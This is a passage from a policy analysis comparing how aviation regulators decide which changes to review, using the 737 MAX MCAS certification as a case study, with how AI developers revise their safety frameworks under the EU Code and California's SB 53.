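| Operating procedures | New procedures | No change | 0 |
| Performance | A possible outage or loss of monitoring | No backup during installation | 1 |
| Staff | Key personnel affected, or new training needed | No effect | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **5** |

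A total of 5 means a limited review. If the provider had rewritten similar code many times without trouble, novelty would score 0, the total would fall to 4, and the change would probably go ahead without review. Fumagalli's examples list rewriting software under both medium and low novelty, so an expert has to choose between them based on the provider's record.

He compared the scores with 120 decisions that EASA's experts had already made. Of these, 64 concerned the Network Manager, which manages the flow of traffic across Europe. Another 52 concerned ESSP, which provides Europe's satellite navigation service for aviation, and four concerned a European database of aeronautical information. The experts had chosen no review in 77 cases, a limited review in 27 and an extensive one in 16. The scores matched the experts' decision in 118 cases.

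Both mismatches were at ESSP, and the totals show that using the scores would have led to less review each time than the experts had carried out. One change would have had no review instead of a limited one, and the other would have had a limited review instead of an extensive one.

A match of 98% is far better than the 64% from always answering "no review". However, Fumagalli derived the criteria from these same decisions and then chose the score bands that gave the closest match. He did not test the method on new decisions, where it would probably do less well. He also acknowledged that the experts' decisions were not necessarily right. The comparison therefore shows that seven simple questions can reproduce most of the experts' decisions, which is useful for consistency. It cannot show whether the experts chose the changes that most needed a review.

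Equal weighting is a more serious weakness, because severity contributes at most 2 of the 14 points. A familiar, narrowly confined change that could cause an accident might score only 2. This could not affect the 120 decisions, because the law then required a review for the two highest severity classes and Fumagalli left those cases out. For the present Regulation, he proposed putting a provider's most severe classes in the same 2-point band. An authority that adopted the method today would need to add a rule that very severe changes always go to review.

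Fumagalli also suggested measuring how far the experts agree, using a statistic called Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed level of agreement and Pₑ is the level expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose three experts score the radar software and differ only on novelty, where two give 1 and the third gives 0. Then P is 0.90, Pₑ is 0.39 and kappa is 0.84. Despite this apparently high agreement, two experts have a total of 5 and would review the change, while the third has a total of 4 and would not.

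Fumagalli proposed that the experts should ideally reach complete agreement, either by discussing their differences and scoring again or by bringing in more colleagues. He recognised that pushing for complete agreement could cause friction and that the extra experts might not agree either. EASA's teams usually had only two members, so adding more would have been a considerable burden.

### How a risky change can escape review

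An authority decides which changes to examine mainly from what providers tell it, usually at an early stage. EASA warns that severity estimates made then will rest on coarse data and should err on the side of caution. Late notice also leaves less time for questions. The Irish Aviation Authority's *European Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/373*, a notification form, requires at least 10 working days' notice for a routine change, 35 for a non-complex one and 90 for a complex one. The authority may review any of them, but a provider that labels a complex change as routine can give the authority as few as 10 working days to notice the mistake, instead of at least 90.

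A notice can also arrive on time but omit important details. According to the guide to EASA's own form, a notice should give enough detail for an initial understanding of the change, covering people, procedures and equipment as applicable. If a provider describes new software but not the retraining that controllers will need, the change looks smaller than it is. That omission alone would lower the score on Fumagalli's scale by 2 points. The authority can ask for more information, but it first has to suspect that something is missing.

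Some changes may never reach the authority because the provider doesn't regard them as changes. France's civil aviation technical centre, STAC, wrote a note, *Notion de changement apporté au système fonctionnel d'un prestataire*, to give French providers and their authority a common understanding of what providers must notify.

A provider can also make a project look smaller by splitting it. Five of Fumagalli's seven criteria, worth 10 of the 14 points, measure how much of the system a change touches or disrupts. If a provider sent separate notices for new hardware, new procedures and new training, each would score lower than the whole project. An AI developer could similarly present one large update as several small ones. The Regulation lets parts of a change enter service separately, but the provider should still describe the whole project at the start, and its argument should cover how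 the parts work together. An authority can look for split projects by reading a provider's recent notices together.

Even a careful review can miss a hazard when a change involves several providers. Suppose a control centre automates the messages that hand aircraft over to a centre in the next country. In its safety argument, the first centre assumes that the neighbour's controllers will spot any missing message, while the neighbour assumes in its own that the new system never loses one. Each argument is consistent, but nobody is guarding against a lost message.

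EASA accepts that authorities cannot rule this out by reviewing each provider's argument separately. It wants all the authorities concerned to review an overall safety case together, but admits that such arrangements are hard to define in advance. The draft rules would have required the parties to agree on shared assumptions and safety measures. After respondents objected, EASA recognised that agreement might not always be possible. Providers must now use only shared assumptions that they have "agreed and aligned". This avoids forcing them to agree, but one party could hold up a change by refusing.

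Familiarity is the hardest factor to judge from outside. A provider may regard an upgrade as routine because it has installed many like it, even if the supplier has rebuilt the product's internals. In Fumagalli's examples, upgrades of off-the-shelf software score 0 for novelty. He recognised that such software can introduce serious security flaws, but expected backup systems, testing and gradual introduction to limit the danger. A record without incidents is also weak evidence if nobody examined the earlier changes closely, because a faulty safety argument may not have led to an incident yet.

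EASA therefore suggests that authorities review some changes at random and check whether the arguments are sound and whether the normal criteria would have selected those changes. This is the only check in its guidance that would let an authority estimate how many faulty arguments get through, and it is optional. A precise estimate needs a large sample. If an authority reviewed 20 randomly chosen changes that its criteria would not have selected and found every argument sound, the share of faulty arguments among such changes could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

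## Judging whether a change to an aircraft design is significant

Almost every change to a certified aircraft design needs approval, but the regulator often lets the manufacturer give that approval. The regulator decides which approvals to keep for itself. An air traffic authority, by contrast, receives notice of changes and chooses which ones to examine.

The approval concerns the type certificate, in which the regulator certifies that a design meets the applicable safety standards. The applicant first classifies each change as minor or major, which affects who may approve it. It then judges whether a major change is "significant", which affects whether the altered design must meet the latest standards or may keep to older ones. Here "significant" only helps determine which standards apply, whereas an Australian airline must wait for the regulator's approval before making a significant change.

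### Minor or major

Rule 21.A.91, which appears with its guidance in EASA's *21.A.90A Scope*, defines a minor change as one with no "appreciable effect" on mass, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects the product's airworthiness or environmental characteristics. Every other change is major. The American definition, in section 21.93 of the FAA's regulations, is almost the same.

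"Appreciable" leaves room for argument, so EASA gives conditions that make a change major. They include changes that:

- alter the aircraft's operating limits
- require a considerable amount of new evidence
- rely on a method of showing compliance that EASA has not accepted for that kind of change
- introduce or affect a function whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

"Hazardous" and "catastrophic" are the two worst grades on the scale engineers use for the effects of a failure. The next two grades down, "major" and "minor", also rate failures, and are separate from the use of the same words to classify changes. A change to a cabin layout is major if it requires reassessing whether passengers can get out in an emergency. If the applicant is unsure, it should consult EASA, and it should record its reasons either way.

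A company that EASA has approved as a design organisation can classify and approve minor changes itself, within the limits of its approval. It can also approve some major changes if its terms of approval allow. For minor changes, it produces the same evidence it would have sent to EASA, keeps it on file and hands it over on request. EASA therefore relies on its earlier examination of the organisation and on later inspections instead of examining each change.

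For other major changes, the applicant applies to EASA and describes every area that the change alters or affects. It also proposes how much of the work EASA should check, based on how likely it is that a breach of the standards has gone unnoticed and how much harm it could do. This resembles the selection test in air traffic services, except that here the applicant makes the first proposal.

### Changes to software

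A few altered lines of code can change how an aircraft flies, so the size of a software change is a poor guide to its importance. Developers give each program a level according to the worst effect its failure could have, with level A for catastrophic effects, B for hazardous and C for major. EASA's guidance then treats a software change as major if the failure effect is at least major and any of these is true:

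- The change alters level A or B code, other than by moving a parameter within a range that earlier tests have already covered.
- The software moves up or down from level A, B or C.
- The developer deeply reworks level C code, for example to suit a new processor.

Engineers apply these tests by carrying out a change impact analysis. They trace the changed code to the requirements it implements, the functions that use its output, and the tests and safety assessments that relied on the old version. They then repeat any tests and assessments that the change has made out of date.

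Suppose a flight-control program multiplies a pilot's input by 0.4, and its developer has verified every value from 0.3 to 0.6. Changing the value to 0.5 would not trigger the first software test, but letting the program act at a speed where it previously did nothing would trigger it, because the developer has to alter the logic. The applicant must assess the function as well as the code, so even the change to 0.5 could be major if it made the aircraft harder to handle.

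The method depends on the initial severity rating. If engineers underestimate what a failure could do, they may assign the software too low a level and then treat later changes to it too lightly.

### Which standards the changed design must meet

Regulators tighten design standards over time, but a manufacturer can keep modifying an old design for decades. According to FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*, the agency wrote the current American rule in 2000 because manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and more products with multiple changes to earlier ones. FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013), a notice on the same rule, explains that incremental changes had accumulated into significant differences from the original product.

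The rule applies the latest standards to a change and the areas it affects, unless an exception allows an earlier version. One exception covers changes that are not significant. Under eCFR's *§ 21.101 Designation of applicable regulations* and its European equivalent, 21.A.101, a change is automatically significant if it fails to preserve any of the following:

| What must stay the same | Example of a significant change |
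|---|---|
| General configuration | A rearrangement that makes the aircraft distinct from other models |
| Principles of construction | New materials or building methods that alter the aircraft's inherent strength and require extensive reinvestigation |
| Assumptions used for certification | Pressurising a fuselage that its designers certified without pressurisation |

The applicant proposes a classification and the regulator decides. EASA tells applicants to group related changes before classifying them. For example, adding seats may require a longer fuselage, which adds weight and may require more thrust, so these changes form one group. New cockpit electronics fitted at the same time are a separate change if the extra seats do not depend on them. Grouping makes it harder to present a large project as several small ones.

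The regulator must also consider earlier changes. In EASA's example, an applicant proposes a 5% weight increase after earlier increases of 4% and 3%, so the change counts as an increase of about 12%. The count restarts when the applicant brings the affected area up to newer standards. Changes in weight, thrust or length can be added up this way because each has its own unit, but there is no unit for adding up a new software function, a sensor it depends on and an assumption about how pilots will react.

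Even if a change is significant, an area it affects can keep to earlier standards if meeting the latest ones would add little safety or be impractical. EASA sees little sense in altering a well-understood design with a good service record just to match a new standard. If a change is so extensive that most of the evidence for the old design no longer applies, EASA calls it "substantial", and the manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate.

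### How MCAS grew

The Boeing 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing applied in 2012 to have the MAX certified as a change to the existing design, and the FAA approved it in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia, and on 10 March 2019 one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people.

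In both 737 MAX crashes, flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The fullest technical account of how the FAA certified MCAS is *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities.

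Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, where the MAX might otherwise have failed the handling requirements. Insurance Journal's *Boeing Withheld Facts on Flight-Control System Blamed for 2 Fatal Crashes* (2020) reports that the FAA had little reason to pay attention to MCAS. A 482-slide presentation from 2012 had two lines on it and treated it as a minor modification. Boeing also indicated that MCAS would not activate often, so the FAA did not review it in detail, according to Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020).

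During test flights in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds because the aircraft behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift. The new version could move the stabiliser more than four times as far. Christopher Hart, who chaired the review, wrote in its introductory letter that MCAS had evolved from a "relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

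Boeing relied on pilots to deal with a false activation. FAA guidance for test flights often allowed a pilot one second to recognise a fault and three more to react, and Boeing assumed these four seconds in its design. The stabiliser moved at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move 1.08 degrees in that time, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome. If the pilot took eight seconds, it would move twice as far. The reviewers found no studies that supported the FAA's figures, and a NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer.

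One compliance test was also less demanding than a real fault could be. To show that pilots could recover from a badly positioned stabiliser, Boeing assumed that it moved at 0.2 degrees per second for three seconds, or 0.6 degrees in total. At the MCAS rate, it would have moved 0.81 degrees in that time.

Boeing rated one kind of MCAS failure as hazardous, which meant that its probability could be no more than one in ten million. The safety assessment reached this target by multiplying two probabilities:

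10⁻⁴ (the system fails) × 10⁻³ (the aircraft is in the relevant flight conditions) = 10⁻⁷

The second factor allowed the system to fail a thousand times more often than it otherwise could. The reviewers thought regulators had intended this factor for choosing flight tests, not for calculating a system's reliability. The factor also does little to limit false alarms, because a faulty sensor can report dangerous flight conditions when the aircraft is flying normally.

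### What reached the FAA

Boeing did not submit certification documents describing the 2016 change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training did not, according to the government account quoted in The National's *Boeing concealed key 737 Max design changes from US regulator, report says*. Some test flights in late 2016 did not help either, because they used the older, weaker version, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*.

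Boeing revised its own hazard assessment. It concluded that a false activation would be catastrophic if the pilot took more than 10 seconds to react, but kept assuming the pilot would react in four seconds. It did not send the revised assessment to the FAA, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*.

The international reviewers found similar gaps in what the FAA did receive. Boeing had not updated the certification plans or a preliminary safety assessment to cover MCAS at low speed. The description of MCAS was scattered across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737. The FAA received a summary of the hazards too late to influence the design. Information about MCAS was also removed from the draft pilots' manual during certification, so the FAA board that assessed training needs was not fully aware of the function.

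Delegation meant that even fewer FAA staff could notice. Under Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets a company's employees make findings on its behalf. The FAA had delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing by late 2013, 79 of 91 by late 2016, and all of them by March 2017. The international reviewers put the initial share higher, at about 40%. They found that the FAA had first kept the MCAS safety documents and later delegated them.

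Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers, who also had to review whatever the FAA had not delegated. The reviewers reported signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegated staff. Company procedures also required these staff to try to resolve problems internally before taking them to the FAA's experts. The reviewers concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to independently assess what Boeing proposed to check. They did not object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities use.

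The Transportation Department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), examined the case twice. Its first report compiled a timeline and made no recommendations (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020). Its 2021 audit found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. According to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, the FAA depended on the manufacturer to point out significant changes, and Boeing had not pointed out MCAS.

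Boeing said in response to the first report that it was committed to transparency with the FAA and had made "robust improvements" to the flight-control system. The Transportation Department, replying for the government, blamed "a lack of effective communication" between the FAA and Boeing, which left the agency with an incomplete understanding of the change. This explanation is consistent with the missing documents but is generous to the FAA, because some of its staff knew about the change and did not make sure the certification engineers knew too.

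The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, published in September 2020, covers the same failures and a separate breach, in which the approved design was adequate but Boeing did not build to it. The 737 MAX has two sensors that measure the angle at which the wing meets the air, and an alert should warn pilots when the readings disagree. Boeing discovered that the alert did not work on more than 80% of these aircraft. According to DeFazio and Larsen, two members of Congress who cited the report in a letter to the Inspector General, Boeing kept building the aircraft that way and concealed the fault from the FAA, airlines and pilots for more than a year.

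### Why following the rule was not enough

The Inspector General and the international reviewers both concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process for choosing which standards applied. That finding does not excuse Boeing for failing to describe the later change. A stricter classification of the MAX would not have guaranteed a closer look at MCAS either, because the rule determines which standards apply, not how thoroughly the FAA checks each system.

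Boeing enlarged MCAS while the FAA was still certifying the MAX. The reviewers found that the certification process lacked reliable ways to send changes to a pending application back through the earlier safety assessments. EASA's current guidance does recognise that a design may evolve during certification and that the applicant may then have to reconsider which standards apply.

The rule covers a change and the "areas affected by the change". The angle sensors fell outside that definition because Boeing had not altered them and MCAS did not affect them. But MCAS relied on a single sensor and could activate if its reading was wrong. The reviewers therefore recommended extending the process to areas "affecting a change".

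MCAS also undermined Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond to a faulty angle reading. Those assumptions came from earlier aircraft, where the fault could not trigger MCAS, and nobody tested the crew's full workload with the new function added. This seems to meet the third criterion, under which a change is significant if certification assumptions no longer hold. However, EASA's examples of that criterion are much more visible changes, such as adapting a land aircraft to operate from water.

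Each part of the MCAS case could seem unremarkable on its own. The sensor was familiar, a military tanker already had a version of MCAS, and the extension to low speed built on a function that the FAA had heard of. Together, they allowed one faulty sensor to trigger repeated nose-down commands. The pilots were the main safeguard, but their manual did not describe MCAS. Nobody reassessed these changes as a whole, and an AI developer could make the same mistake by comparing each update only with the previous one.

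The reviewers believed, in hindsight, that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, and their reasoning is plausible. MCAS used the stabiliser in a new way, to change how the pilot's control column felt. If the FAA's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have demanded a separate analysis. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to raise and lower the nose.

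The FAA and the international reviewers disagree about how much of an aircraft to reassess when its design changes. In its 2013 notice, the FAA said the rule was meant to evaluate a proposed change and its effects, not to recertify the entire product. The international reviewers wanted applicants to assume that a change affects the whole aircraft until they show otherwise.

Fully reassessing an aircraft after every change would remove much of the benefit of building on a proven design. Certification also had a strong record, with one fatal airliner crash worldwide for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. The reviewers therefore made the depth of assessment proportional to a change's effect on the aircraft. Someone must still look at the whole aircraft first to estimate that effect, a step that was missing for MCAS.

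### Reforms after the crashes

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and kept it out of service for nearly two years. The FAA (2021) identified two safety issues with MCAS: it used a single angle-of-attack sensor, and a reset let it issue repeated commands. Boeing's redesigned software compares both sensors and activates only once each time the aircraft reaches a high angle of attack.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can command a safety-critical flight function without the pilot's instruction. They must also report later design changes that would materially alter what they have already submitted. The FAA must set milestones during certification at which it checks whether a system has changed enough to count as novel. If these duties had applied in 2016, Boeing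 would have had to report the new version of MCAS, whether or not it thought the change was significant.

The Act also limits delegation. The FAA must review the assumptions about human behaviour behind certain critical systems before it delegates findings on those systems, and it approves the people a manufacturer chooses to act on the FAA's behalf. Pilots' manuals must describe systems like MCAS and explain how to respond if they fail. The FAA has also used technical advisory boards for second reviews of designs. It formed one to recertify the 737 MAX and had another for the Boeing 777X, according to an FAA statement quoted by Union College.

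The changed product rule itself has been slower to change. The Act told the FAA to re-examine the practices behind such approvals with other countries' regulators, but did not rewrite the criteria. In 2021 the FAA accepted all 14 of the Inspector General's recommendations and indicated that they could take five years to carry out, according to NWPB's *Watchdog Faults FAA For ‘Significant Misunderstanding’ Of Flight System*. In June 2026, after those five years had passed, the Inspector General still listed the recommendation to update the rule as open. The American regulation still had the same three criteria in August 2026.

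The international reviewers criticised FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016) for focusing on large structural changes when explaining what counts as substantial, and for leaving out changes to software or the crew's role. In a report published by the FAA, an advisory committee has since analysed possible criteria that include changes to aircraft systems. In a later addendum (FAA, 2026), the committee recommends clearer definitions of general configuration, principles of construction and the assumptions used for certification.

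A clearer definition of assumptions could help an applicant recognise that new software has invalidated an old expectation about pilots, but only if someone compares the software with that expectation. The rule still requires applicants to look for areas that a change affects, not for unchanged parts that the change depends on.

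## Updating a developer's safety framework

Under the EU's Code, a developer can change any part of its Framework, including the safeguards it promises and the level of risk it accepts, without the AI Office's consent. The developer must explain each change and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. California requires developers to publish important changes within 30 days. OpenAI and Anthropic have relaxed earlier commitments by revising their policies. An airline would have needed approval before making comparable changes to its safety policy.

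### When a developer must reassess its Framework

Measure 1.3 of the European Commission's Code requires a developer to keep its Framework up to date and "at least state-of-the-art". The developer must also carry out a Framework assessment every 12 months, counted from the date it places its model on the market. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined, or will undermine, the adequacy of the Framework or its own adherence to it. The Code gives three examples of such grounds:

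- The developer will change how it builds models, and this could foreseeably make the risks of at least one model unacceptable.
- A serious incident or near miss, involving its own models or similar ones, probably means that the risks of at least one of its models are unacceptable.
- The risks of at least one model have changed materially or are likely to, for instance because a safeguard has become less effective or the model has gained new capabilities.

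An incident at a rival can therefore trigger an assessment if the two companies' models are similar. But all three examples concern models and their dangers, not a decision to rewrite the Framework. A developer that plans to drop a commitment for commercial reasons might have to assess the Framework first, because the rewrite could undermine the Framework's adequacy, but the Code does not make this explicit.

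A Framework assessment covers adequacy and adherence. For adequacy, the developer judges whether its processes and measures suit the risks of its models, given how it develops, sells and uses them now and expects to over the next 12 months. For adherence, it lists each failure to follow the Framework since the last assessment, the reasons for it, and any safeguards still needed to keep following the Framework. If it finds a risk of future failures, it must draw up a plan to prevent them.

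The developer must then make any appropriate update without undue delay. Under the Code, it can remedy a breach by changing either its conduct or the rule it broke.

### Confirmation comes before notice

Every update must have a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the developer changed the Framework. The developer then confirms the update through an internal process that the Framework must describe.

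OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its Framework under the Code, describes one such process. The company's legal department oversees updates. OpenAI presents material updates to a committee of its parent foundation's board and to the directors of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and publishes its reasons for these updates within 30 days.

Under Measure 1.4, the developer must give the AI Office unredacted access to the Framework and to each update within five business days of confirmation. The measure does not mention the assessment that led to the update. A developer could confirm a weaker safeguard on a Monday, start relying on it on Tuesday and give the AI Office access the following Monday.

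A developer must confirm its first Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. If it notifies the Commission on 1 March and plans to release the model on 1 April, it must confirm the Framework by 18 March. The AI Office might not see the Framework until 25 March, a week before release. It could raise concerns in that week, but the developer does not need the Office's agreement to release the model.

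The Code does limit what an update may contain. The AI Office could argue that a weakened Framework is no longer state-of-the-art, or that the developer can no longer justify its models' risks, but the change would already be in force. A Framework must also describe whether, and through what process, governments influence the developer's decisions to proceed with a model. A developer could use this provision to give the AI Office a say, or it could state that no such process exists.

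### Publication duties in American states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the public may not learn the reasons until a month after the change. The Code's notice covers every update and arrives sooner, but it goes to the AI Office rather than the public.

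The developer is the first to judge whether a modification is material, much as an airline is the first to judge whether a change is significant. SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. This makes the framework enforceable, but it also gives a developer that expects to break a commitment a reason to delete that commitment first.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, says that California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. It describes the state's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies verify what they disclose. This verification can expose a bad revision but does not stop a developer from putting it into effect.

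### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, adopted its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under the framework, OpenAI rated each risk as low, medium, high or critical and could release a model only if the rating after safeguards was medium or lower. The framework had no exception for cases where a rival had weaker safeguards.

The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped the two lower ratings, which OpenAI said had played no operational role. OpenAI may now release a model with "High" capability if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new version also lets OpenAI lower its safeguard requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without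 comparable safeguards. OpenAI must meet three conditions:

- Its assessment must show that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support this.

OpenAI's reason is that a rival's release could raise the baseline risk and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from another company's model, blocking the same request on ChatGPT may prevent few attacks. That is reasonable for a single decision, but if every developer adopted the same clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company and say that its own change added little to the total risk.

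Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and of another change, which turned mandatory testing for disinformation risks into a voluntary consideration. OpenAI wrote in the framework that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would handle the problem through usage rules and investigations of misuse. It later reversed part of this decision because of the Code. In its 2026 governance framework, OpenAI includes harmful manipulation among its systemic risks, though it calls its approach "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it.

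The online review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible and welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

A former employee accused OpenAI of weakening a safety rule without including the change in its changelog. According to *OpenAI just gave itself wiggle room on safety*, the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are versions given extra training for a particular purpose. This training can bring out dangerous abilities that the standard version does not show. None of the changelog's 12 entries mentions the change. The new text gives fine-tuning as an example of what testers should do if OpenAI plans to release the model's weights, the numbers that make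 up the model. A regulator that relied on the changelog would have missed the change, so the AI Office needs to compare the full texts of successive versions.

Within OpenAI, a group of senior staff reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then makes the decision, which the board can reverse. The public learned of the new version on 15 April 2025, the date on the document. Neither the Code nor SB 53 existed yet, so OpenAI had no duty under them to notify anyone.

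### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to PC Gamer, the original policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

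Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", meaning the industry recommendations. A commitment to delay development and deployment remains in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress:

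- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

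The two conditions don't cover what may be the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case.

The new version also adds duties. Anthropic must publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report covering all its publicly deployed models. It must obtain outside review of any Risk Report that covers highly capable models and has significant redactions. It plans to maintain or improve its existing protections against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons.

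In a post explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- **Unclear test results.** Models had approached the policy's capability thresholds without clearly crossing them. A long laboratory trial on biological risks had also produced ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.
- **Slow government action.** Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would persuade governments and other companies to act, but American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
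- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** Anthropic cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It had considered defining the future safeguards so that it could easily meet them, but decided this would defeat the policy's purpose.

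The commentator thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the matter closely believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any such commitment by an AI company worthless. According to Semafor, a member of Anthropic's board defended the change as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", although the purpose of such a constraint is to remove flexibility when temptation is strongest.

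Anthropic's argument about rivals is strongest against an indefinite halt to training and weaker against a narrower promise, such as delaying a release until the company has finished specified safeguards that it can build alone. The ambiguous test results do not clearly favour the change either, because Anthropic had been applying stricter safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, and could have continued.

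Nine months later, Anthropic delayed a model anyway. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the delay as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The company's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

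The delay shows that a company can pause without a standing commitment. But Anthropic chose the length and will judge whether its progress is satisfactory, and delaying a release by six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than halting training for a long time. Amodei (2026) announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he wrote that control over AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Version 3.0 moved Anthropic from something closer to "required" towards "willing".

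The public learned of version 3.0 on the day it took effect. Anthropic's policy requires publication no later than that date. The company's board must approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold itself to account. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* had earlier questioned what a commitment was worth if the company could walk it back without public scrutiny. A spokesperson pointed to this process in response.

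The policy's changelog covers version 3.0 in two sentences, one of which refers readers to the explanatory post. Anthropic (2026) provides marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1 to 3.4 on its policy page, but not for version 3.0. Because version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, a line-by-line comparison would be of limited use, and readers have to work out which old commitments were removed.

### Voluntary policies outside the legal framework

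The duties to explain framework changes may not have applied to Anthropic's revision. The company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. According to Anthropic's page on voluntary commitments, that document addresses SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. If the pause commitment appeared only in the voluntary policy, Anthropic could remove it without modifying the framework that the law covers.

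OpenAI has had a similar division since May 2026. OpenAI (2026) describes its governance framework as a response to specific legal obligations, and its Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including practices that go beyond the law. But the governance framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on releases. OpenAI could therefore edit the Preparedness Framework to change arrangements that the governance framework relies on.

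A developer can cover both the Code and SB 53 in one document, and METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a template that marks which passages come from each. Companies have a fair reason to keep a separate policy, since they may be more willing to promise things the law does not require if they can later withdraw those promises. An airline has less room to do this because ORO.GEN.130 applies to the safety policy as an element of the management system. It could not avoid approval by moving its main safety promises to another document.

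### The same revisions under airline rules

The table treats each AI policy as if it were part of an airline's management system. It applies the European rule, which sorts changes by subject, and the Australian test of whether a change maintains or improves safety. The classifications require some judgement because airlines do not make these exact changes.

| Revision | European rule | Australian rule |
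|---|---|---|
| OpenAI may lower safeguards in response to rivals (April 2025) | Prior approval, because it qualifies a basic safety promise | Prior approval, unless the three conditions would maintain safety |
| OpenAI stops requiring tests of fine-tuned models (April 2025) | Notification, because it concerns the method of assessing risk | Prior approval if testers are more likely to miss dangerous abilities |
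| Anthropic narrows protection against theft by insiders (May 2025) | Notification, because it concerns a particular safeguard | Prior approval, unless the excluded threat is irrelevant to safety |
| Anthropic removes its unilateral pause commitment (February 2026) | Prior approval, because it changes the overall approach to safety | Prior approval, unless the change maintains or improves safety |
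| Anthropic gives its trust power to approve outside reviewers (April 2026) | Probably prior approval, because it alters lines of accountability | Notification, unless it counts as a change to formal reporting lines |

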